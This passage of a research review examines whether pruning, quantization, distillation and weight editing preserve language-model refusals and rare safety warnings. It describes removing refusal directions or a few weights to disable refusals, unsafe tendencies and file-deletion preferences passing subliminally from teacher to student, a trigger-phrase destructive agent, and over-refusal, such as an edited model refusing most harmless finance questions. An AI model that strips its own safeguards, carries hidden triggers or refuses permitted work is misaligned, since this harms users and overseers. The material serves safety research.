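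With 30% of its channels pruned, the protected Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 0.741 in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and responding accordingly. Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model as perfect on this measure, so the protected model handled about a quarter of the prompts differently from the original. They give 0.575 for ordinary pruning in their text but 0.624 in their results table, which means protection raised accuracy by either 17 or 12 points. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised accuracy by about four points (0.858 compared with 0.820).

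This protection depends on first detecting the danger. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same collection as the recorded ones. A hazard that produces unfamiliar activity might not trigger the protection, and the model would then get ordinary pruning. For example, a question about replacing table salt may look much more like a cooking question than like the recorded harmful prompts.

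Al Hakim and colleagues protect the same weights for every prompt. They score each weight by

safety score = I_safe − β × I_general,

where I is the average squared gradient, a measure of how strongly the weight affects the model's errors on some set of examples. For I_safe they used 128 items from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and for I_general they used ordinary instructions. The number β sets how much to penalise weights that matter for everything. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and quantize the rest to four bits with AWQ.

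The protected models were usually safer than ordinary AWQ models, and often safer than the originals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies to harmful requests in Korean was 15.2% before quantization, 9.6% after ordinary AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic, the shares were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. Keeping weights unchanged can't by itself make a model so much safer than the original, so the partial quantization must have changed its behaviour in some other way. The model may have become more cautious in general, and a high score on harmful requests can't rule that out.

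Protecting weights also means the model shrinks much less. If 60% of the weights have 16 bits and 40% have four, the average is 11.2 bits, a reduction of 30% instead of the 75% from storing every weight in four bits. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried protecting only 20% of the weights, which would lower the average to 6.4 bits. Llama then gave harmful replies to 4.8% of one set of English requests, compared with 6.1% for the original, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

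Developers can also retrain a model after compressing it. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They tested refusals with 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, a set designed to catch over-refusal. The models refused 66–97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards.

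These losses were apparent because the pruned models also lost nearly all their ability to do arithmetic or call software tools. Some of the replies that didn't refuse may also have been useless. Dhoka and colleagues identified refusals by looking for set phrases and didn't judge whether the other replies were harmful.

Retraining restored many refusals, but the result depended heavily on the training data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When the retraining data included refusals written by the original model, the repaired model copied its over-refusal and refused 59% of harmless prompts. A second version was retrained on a mixture chosen to restore the model's overall abilities, which happened to contain no safety examples. It refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but also only 50% of unsafe ones.

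A common *balanced score*, which averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, can hide a loss of refusals. The score is (97 + 49)/2 = 73 for the original Qwen model and (50 + 94)/2 = 72 for the version retrained without safety examples. The retrained model scores only one point lower, although it answers half of the unsafe prompts and the original answered 3%.

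A model can also refuse too much. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removes weights to make models safer, and it reduced unsafe answers to about 4% in two Mistral models while keeping over-refusal moderate. One of the methods it was compared with produced no unsafe answers but refused every harmless request.

Other repairs adjust the weights after quantization. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-Aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* proposes a patch for models that have become less safe. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le moves the quantized weights back towards values associated with safe behaviour.

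Because the damage arose at the start of the exchange, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran every expert for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and the reduced number after that. This repair doesn't require choosing safety-related parts. On 889 new harmful requests, running fewer experts throughout had raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 points in the three affected models. With the repair, the rise was 0.6 to 2.6 points. The models kept at least 85% of the gain in speed when they processed 8 or 32 requests at once.

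Because this repair treats every prompt alike, it has a better chance of covering a hazard nobody listed in advance. But it only protects the opening of a reply, which is where refusals normally appear. A warning about bromide might come several sentences into an otherwise helpful answer, when the model is again running with fewer experts.

### Common refusals and rare ones

All these refusal results are limited because the harmful requests in sets like AdvBench are mostly blatant and of the kind that developers train models to refuse. A compressed model that still refuses them could have lost its response to an unusual hazard, which it may have recognised by a smaller margin even before compression.

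A method that uses the same kind of requests to decide which weights to protect has a similar blind spot. If refusing an unusual hazardous request depends on weights that AdvBench prompts don't use, the safety score won't reflect their importance. Tests on more blatant requests would still suggest that the protection worked.

The closest thing to a comparison of common and rare refusals is a breakdown by language. Al Hakim and colleagues gave their models the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. English is by far the most common of the three in most training data. The table shows the share of safe replies before and after four-bit GPTQ quantization.

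| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |

In all three models, Korean and Arabic lost more than English. A developer who tested Qwen only in English would have seen no change. The Llama result is less informative because its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so an ordinary test would have revealed the damage. Some of the lost replies may also have become nonsensical instead of harmful, since Al Hakim and colleagues categorized nonsense separately. Qwen provides the best evidence here of a loss that English tests would miss, because its multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

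This fits the worry about rare behaviour, but it doesn't show that rarity itself is the cause. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that even uncompressed models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data. Refusals in those languages may already be close to failing, which would make them more vulnerable to any disturbance.

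The best evidence that protection can extend beyond the examples used to build it also comes from tests across languages. Al Hakim and colleagues used English requests to choose which weights to protect, but the largest improvements were in Korean and Arabic. However, translating a request doesn't change the danger in it, and protection might not extend as easily to unfamiliar dangers.

There is some reason to think that some refusals wouldn't survive pruning or quantization. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separated a model's general harm signal from its signals for specific categories of harm. The category signals affected whether the model refused, even after the researchers removed the part they shared with the general signal. So a compression method could preserve the general signal and still damage the response to one category. The experiment didn't involve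 compression, and its categories are broad, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

None of these experiments sorts refusals by how rare the hazard is. Doing so would require testing the model before and after compression on hazards that range from familiar to obscure, all of which the original model handles correctly. The replies would also have to be scored on whether they include a warning about the hazard. The bromide question is not a forbidden request, so refusing it would be a mistake, and a judge checking for help with wrongdoing would find nothing wrong with an answer that recommended bromide.

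## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's rare behaviour?

Pruning and quantization start from the original model's weights and damage some of them. A distilled student may instead start from random weights or from a separately trained smaller model. Distillation trains it to match the teacher's outputs on a chosen set of prompts, called the *transfer set*. The student can therefore lack a rare behaviour because the teacher's outputs on those prompts never included it. There is also evidence that students pick up traits nobody meant to pass on.

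### Copying answers and copying probabilities

In the simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes an answer to each prompt and the student trains to reproduce it. If the answer to prompt x consists of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the student's probability for each token. This needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models that reveal nothing else.

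A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them at every position. The loss is then the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution q to the student's distribution p, added up over positions t and over every token v in the vocabulary:

Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log [qₜ(v)/pₜ(v)].

Some methods swap p and q. In *on-policy* distillation the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it.

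Suppose the teacher opens its reply to an everyday prompt with a warning 1% of the time. If the student trains on a single reply sampled from the teacher, there is a 99% chance that the reply doesn't open with the warning. If the student instead trains to match the teacher's probabilities, the warning's 1% probability is part of the training target every time the prompt is used.

But neither loss has a term for a prompt that isn't in the transfer set, and a random set of prompts can miss a rare one just as a calibration sample can. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason. Matching the teacher on some inputs and outputs doesn't logically imply matching it on others, but this doesn't establish how often a student loses rare behaviour. A student trained on warnings about other chemicals might well generalise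 to bromide.

### What a top-K loss leaves out

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing a probability for every token in Llama 3's vocabulary, at each position in a trillion tokens of text, would take 128 petabytes. To save space, many developers keep only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. If the loss ignores the other tokens, training pushes the student's probabilities for them towards zero. In one of Anshumann and colleagues' tests, a small student trained to match the teacher's top 12 tokens predicted text worse than a student trained without a teacher.

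A common repair puts all the remaining tokens into a single bucket. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, use this loss at each position:

Σ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)] + Q log (Q/P).

The sum covers the teacher's top K tokens, Q is the teacher's total probability for everything else, and P is the student's total for the same tokens. Here is an invented example with K = 2, for the first word of a reply about replacing salt:

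| First word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| "You" | 70% | 70% |
| "Sodium" | 25% | 25% |
| "Don't" | 4% | 0.1% |
| Anything else | 1% | 4.9% |

The loss is zero because both models have 5% in the bucket, yet the student has almost stopped producing "Don't". The full KL divergence is 0.132. The difference is always Q times the KL divergence within the bucket, here 0.05 × 2.63. Huang and Wei (2026) prove the matching result with p and q swapped in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*.

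For a token in the bucket, the gradient with respect to the student's raw score is p(v)(1 − Q/P). This doesn't depend on the teacher's probability for that particular token, so the way the student divides probability among the bucket's tokens depends largely on its earlier training.

Top-K matching poses less risk to a warning that the teacher gives reliably. Guo and colleagues use K = 50 in their main recipe, and a token outside the top 50 can't have a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. A first word that the teacher chooses most of the time will therefore always be in the top 50. So top-K matching mainly risks losing outputs that are rare on a given prompt. A reliable response to a rare prompt is at risk only if the prompt is missing from the transfer set.

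The bucket also recovers only part of what plain top-K matching loses. Anshumann and colleagues found that, with 50 tokens, it closed 59% of the gap between training without a teacher and matching every probability, compared with 5% for the plain version. They got better results by sampling tokens in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. Rare tokens then appear seldom but have the right weight on average, and about 12 distinct tokens per position were enough to do as well as matching every probability.

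Guo and colleagues built their method to repair models that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe. The student learns from the original safe model on harmful prompts and from the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks. Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 62.1% to 2.4% after training on 1,500 examples, only 250 of which were harmful prompts. The model kept its skill at writing database queries.

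When Guo and colleagues removed the usual chat formatting from the test prompts, the student's rate of harmful answers rose to 19.7%, close to the original model's 18.6% under the same conditions. They treat this rise as a limit of such repairs, but the student seems to have copied its teacher's weakness along with its refusals. Because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, the results can't show whether the student also regained refusals of unusual hazards.

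### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three teachers of seven to nine billion parameters into students of two to three billion from the same families. The students already refused most harmful requests. The researchers trained them on about 15,000 harmless instructions, none of which called for a refusal, and gave equal weight to the dataset's own answers and the teacher's probabilities.

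They also varied the *prompt template*, the formatting around a request. They used either plain text or a chat template, which adds markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered on two of the four safety tests, always with the chat template. The last column is for students trained on the dataset's answers without a teacher.

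| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
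| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the other two tests, the students distilled with the chat template also became less safe, though none answered more than 11% of the requests. Usefulness, scored by word overlap with reference answers, rose from 20–22 to 29–30 with the chat template and to about 24 with plain text, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would have preferred the less safe students.

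The last column suggests that much of this damage comes from any further training on harmless conversations, though Budathoki and colleagues present it as an effect of distillation. Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both tests lost as much when trained without a teacher. Distillation did add to the damage on HarmBench for Llama and Gemma.

They suggest training on plain text and deploying with the chat template. Refusals held up better in the format not used for training, but this offers little protection if users can choose the format. When they tested with plain text, the Gemma student distilled on plain text answered 41.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation, and the rates for the Llama and Qwen students also rose by more than 12 points.

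The teacher's template matters too. Gemma answered 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used the chat template during training, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues consider the student's template the main cause, but these figures suggest that it matters more whether the two templates match. A student may also simply learn less from a teacher that reads a different format.

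### A safer teacher can make students less safe

Adding refusals to the transfer set, the obvious remedy, can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students to reproduce OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these.

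| Student | Before | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training and found that Llama's small rise was within the variation between runs, but the changes in the other two models were not. Larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

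The transfer set consisted entirely of harmful prompts, so a lack of coverage can't be the explanation. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the kind of answers the set contained. An automated judge classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive topic carefully without giving dangerous help. Boundary answers train a student on long, engaged replies to alarming questions without showing it the judgement that kept those replies safe. Removing the boundary answers helped all three students, as the last column shows, though it also changed the amount and length of the training text.

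Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students lost some of what they had learned in earlier training. The students' scores on school arithmetic fell by about 5 to 8 points, and removing the boundary answers didn't restore them. Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were nonsensical or irrelevant, so part of its increase in unsafe answers in that language came from becoming more coherent.

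The right reply to the bromide question is a careful answer with a warning, which is closer to the boundary answers than to the simple refusals. A developer who applies the fix, removing boundary answers to protect ordinary refusals, may also remove the best examples of how to handle an unusual hazard.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student can acquire a trait from its teacher even when the trait never appears in the training data, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as reliable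 in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but Cloud and colleagues found it for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Shared starting weights help to explain how this is possible. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's plus a small change d. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

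d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's training step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This holds only for small changes and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait transfers to the student. The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models and lists of numbers to test how much it matters that the teacher and student share a starting point. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

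| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is usually tiny without one. Exceptions included a rise of 61.1 points between models that shared neither. In a second model family, OLMo, the gap was smaller (9.6 points with the same model and 2.5 with neither shared).

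The follow-ups disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues produced it by training all of a Pythia model's weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended strongly on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of replies when the test used the same system prompt as training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A developer who tests for only one trait in one format could therefore miss an inherited trait.

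Weakened refusals can spread from teacher to student in a similar way to a fondness for wolves. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed refusals in two teachers and trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. Each student began as the unmodified version of its teacher. When the Qwen2.5-7B teacher answered 92% of harmful requests unsafely, its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unmodified teacher. The Llama-2 student's rate stayed at 5% when its teacher's was 45%, then rose to 25% when the teacher's reached 94%.

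In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) did something similar with agents that manage files and accounts. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting things, had it plan tasks that needed no deletion, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. In a simulated system, students trained on the remaining plans irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the filter may have contributed to the transfer by changing which tasks remained.

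In all these cases the teacher had a tendency that would show up in many situations. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a particular trigger phrase, which is much closer to rare behaviour. On prompts with the phrase, the teacher chose a destructive action first in 18.4–64.4% of trials, depending on the training run, but its students inherited none of this. They caution that this teacher had learned its behaviour less strongly. Still, this is the most relevant result here, and it does not support the hope that a narrow, useful response such as the bromide warning would pass through unrelated data.

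### Leaving unwanted abilities behind

Developers sometimes want the student not to inherit an ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. *Unlearning* is meant to remove such an ability from a model, but it usually only suppresses it, and a little further training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that distilling the model afterwards can make the removal last.

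Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model, as a student, to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained this student on Korean again, it recovered the language quickly. A second student, which started from random weights and matched the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two students gave nearly the same outputs before this Korean training, so the difference must have come from what their starting weights contained.

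The result also held with imperfect teachers. Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability in a model with ordinary unlearning, distilled that model into a fresh student, and found that the student relearned the ability much more slowly than its teacher. To save computing, they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights only partly before distilling into it:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

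A larger α makes the removal more lasting but requires more training to restore everything else. The parameter β sets how strong the noise is. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. On a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B, general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, which Lee and colleagues attribute to too little distillation.

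The experiment is useful evidence for the worry about rare behaviour, because distilling into a fresh student doesn't distinguish unwanted abilities from valuable ones. If the teacher's outputs during distillation don't reflect its knowledge of bromide, a student that starts from random weights may never learn it. But Lee and colleagues removed whole languages and kinds of arithmetic by suppressing them in the teacher. They didn't test whether a student loses behaviour that the teacher still readily produces when prompted, but that the transfer set rarely elicits.

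### What decides whether a rare behaviour is passed on

If the transfer set includes questions like the bromide one and the teacher answers them with a warning, the student trains directly on the warning and can learn it with either loss. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that the student may still not learn it, since a student can copy the engaged tone of a careful answer without its caution.

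If no such question appears, the outcome depends mostly on the student's starting weights. A student that starts from random weights can only generalise from any warnings in its training data. One that began as a separate chat model may give the warning because of its own earlier training rather than anything inherited from the teacher, and distillation on harmless tasks could weaken that behaviour. A student built from the teacher's own weights starts with more of the teacher's behaviour but may still lose some of it. Dhoka and colleagues' pruned Qwen model still refused far less than the original after retraining without safety examples.

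Shared weights may also make it easier for a student to inherit broad, unwanted tendencies than responses to rare inputs. Present evidence suggests that a student can absorb a general tendency to comply or to delete files from data with no mention of it, but probably needs specific examples to learn a response tied to one unusual input.

Developers can supply those examples fairly easily because they can still query the teacher. Guo and colleagues' repair used 250 harmful prompts, a small part of an already small training set. However, developers can supply examples only for hazards they have thought of.

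## What happens when a model is edited through a few safety-related weights?

Editing a model changes only the few parts that seem to control a behaviour, but the requests used to find those parts may not include unusual hazards. How serious this omission is depends on how compactly the model stores its refusals.

### Is refusal a single direction?

At each layer, a model's internal activity is a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Subtracting the average point for harmless requests from the average point for harmful ones gives a direction:

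r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one such direction strongly controlled refusal in each model they studied. Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones, according to the summary in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026).

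Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Both results hold only for the requests tested. The direction is also based on an average over harmful requests, so unusual hazards have little influence on it. With 128 harmful requests, each contributes less than 1% of that average.

Also in 2024, Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of a model's weights were critical to its safe behaviour. Together, the two results made refusal look like a small mechanism that researchers could find, protect or adjust.

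Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that, in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of different kinds of refusal. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice and requests too incomplete to answer. Directions from different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Directions computed from two samples of the same category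 usually had a similarity of at least 0.95, so the differences between categories aren't just sampling noise.

Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the strengths reported for Gemma-2-9B, the model refused 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal. A developer trying to restore one missing refusal this way would probably make the model refuse almost everything.

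Removal gave a less uniform result. Without the general safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues say that safety refusals collapsed, but in their pooled test, removing this direction reversed only 1.8–14.1% of refusals. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two tests used very different requests. In the pooled test, removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories reversed 69.5–87.1% of refusals and left 13–31% in place, which suggests that a large shared mechanism accounts for many refusals but not all.

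Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features shared across categories and a larger set that appeared in only one or a few. They think these less widely shared features mainly affect style, but the form of an answer can matter for safety. For example, the bromide question calls for a warning instead of a refusal.

Some features also affect *whether* a model refuses a particular kind of request. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals to produce harmful content with its refusals to reveal the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Disabling the features linked to one kind of refusal mainly reduced refusals of that kind. A single direction may therefore describe most refusals well but miss part of what produces refusals in a particular category. All these categories are broad, so the experiments don't show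 whether rare hazards have their own features.

### The direction can survive when refusals don't

Kadadekar also measured refusal directions in the AWQ and GPTQ models from the quantization audit. Every quantized model's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, an angle of at most about 14 degrees. This was true even of the Llama-3.2-1B model whose refusal rate fell by 68.2 points. Similarity did not distinguish the models that had lost many refusals from the others.

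A core mechanism can look almost unchanged even though the behaviour it supports has disappeared. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, but not how far each request moves the model's activity along them. Suppose harmful requests move the activity ten units along a direction in the original model and four units along the same direction in the compressed one, and later layers trigger a refusal only at six units or more. The similarity is 1, but the compressed model no longer refuses. An average over many requests can also stay almost the same when a few unusual requests no longer move the activity at all.

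Measuring the distance moved doesn't solve the problem. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* measured it in two models and many altered versions of each. After four-bit quantization, Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 percentage points more likely to continue a harmful reply when given its opening, and its activity moved less far in the refusal direction, as expected. But in other versions, the movement shrank by nearly as much without the model complying more often. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44, which could be due to chance.

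In Llama-3.2-3B, quantization reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points, and activity moved slightly further in the refusal direction. Across 14 versions, the correlation between these two changes was −0.54, but in the version whose behaviour changed most, activity moved in the opposite direction to the one expected.

Pruning may disturb the mechanism more than quantization does. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a direction that passed the necessity and sufficiency tests in every compressed Llama model they examined. The best layer or token position for finding it changed in four of five pruned models and in none of the four quantized ones.

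They connect this change with a loss of safety, but their results support that explanation only loosely. When they pruned Llama-3-8B using harmful requests and refusals as calibration data, the direction's position changed, but the model still answered only 1% of plain harmful requests, the same as the original. When they used ordinary instructions instead, the position stayed the same and the model answered 4%. With adversarial text added to the requests, the first pruned model answered 4% and the second 13%. These tests used only 100 requests, but they suggest that calibration data may matter more than the direction's position.

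A compressed model could also keep its refusal mechanism but fail to trigger it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) compressed the prompt instead of the model, and harmful requests that the model normally refused no longer activated its refusal direction. Something similar could happen if a compressed model could no longer recognise an unusual hazard. Checking the refusal direction on familiar requests would not reveal this problem.

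### Which layers and weights carry refusal?

Zong and colleagues looked for the weights that make a model refuse requests by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They compared attention weights, which move information between tokens, with MLP weights, which process each token separately. They tested the models on requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. The table shows how many of 30 refusals each transplant recovered.

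| Model pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen-based | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama-based | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-based | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

MLP weights clearly accounted for more of the refusals. But in the Llama pair, copying these weights recovered 70% of refusals on TwinPrompt and 13% on another test, so a researcher who used only TwinPrompt would have greatly overestimated how much of the refusal behaviour they explained. In the Qwen pair, copying MLP weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests.

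Zong and colleagues added the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. In all six searches, the best block to add first was the same one, about a third of the way through the model. In five of the six, adding another block sometimes reduced refusals. The effect of a part therefore depends on which other parts are present, so ranking parts one at a time can misrepresent their combined effect.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, ran the opposite test, looking for the fewest layers they could damage to disable refusal. In three models, damaging five to seven consecutive layers (11–16% of the total) was enough. These layers were between about a third and three-quarters of the way through the network. Both experiments suggest that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, but they don't identify the same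 location. They also test different things, since the layers that are enough to create refusals in one model may not be the ones another model needs in order to refuse.

It is also unclear whether different methods find the same weights. Orgad and colleagues compared a set of refusal-related weights found with their own method to a set about 2,600 times larger found with Wei and colleagues' method. Removing either set had similar effects. They describe the 0.02% overlap between the sets as near zero. But if they calculated it as they did elsewhere, by dividing the number of shared weights by the number of distinct weights in the two sets combined, the difference in size would limit the overlap to about 0.04%. In that case, about half of the smaller set could lie inside the larger one.

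### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

In their main experiment, Orgad and colleagues targeted a different behaviour, the writing of a harmful answer once refusal has failed. They edited Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

For each harmful request and answer, they defined the loss L as −log p(answer | request), so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to give that answer. They then scored each weight W by

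score = W × ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the examples. This is the SNIP score with its sign kept, which shows whether a weight helps or hinders the harmful answer. If a weight of 0.2 has a gradient of −0.5, its score is −0.1, and removing it raises the loss by about 0.1, so the weight was helping.

Some of these weights also matter for ordinary tasks. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored every weight on harmless instructions too, this time by absolute value, and removed only the difference between two sets:

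removed weights = top fraction q for harmful answers − top fraction p for ordinary tasks.

This left only 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights to remove, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. For Llama, q was 0.004%, so at least three-quarters of the weights that most supported harmful answers must also have ranked highly for ordinary tasks.

Removing a few safety-related weights greatly reduced harmful answers when Orgad and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful reply. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and gave specific help. Llama's score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's fell from 0.17 to zero. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell by about four points in both. Removing equally many random weights of similar size made almost no difference.

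The edit also reduced kinds of harm that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. Editing weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded requests that fit both the category used to choose the weights and the category being tested, such as malware that steals personal data. This is good evidence that an edit can reach beyond the cases used to design it. But developers commonly train models to refuse all these kinds of request, so an unusual hazard might still fall outside the shared mechanism.

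Safety training seems to make the mechanism more separable. Without losing more than five points on TriviaQA, the researchers could reduce harmfulness by up to 47.5% in the original Llama model and up to 92.2% in the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

They followed this change through successive stages of training in OLMo-3-7B. With refusal disabled and a ten-point loss allowed, they could reduce harmfulness by 38.5% after the model had trained on example answers, and by 94.1% after it had also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The comparison doesn't isolate safety training from other training at that stage. But if safety training caused the difference, a hazard it never covered may be less separable, and an edit might miss it.

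### What else the edit changed

Standard tests showed only modest losses, mostly in following instructions. Orgad and colleagues also asked the model harmless questions about finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

| Model | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0.0% → 73.0% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
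| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0.0% → 45.9% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

The edited Llama model stopped answering most of these questions, which were harmless but close to the requests the edit was meant to change. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered. A developer who relied on the standard tests would have missed how severe this damage was.

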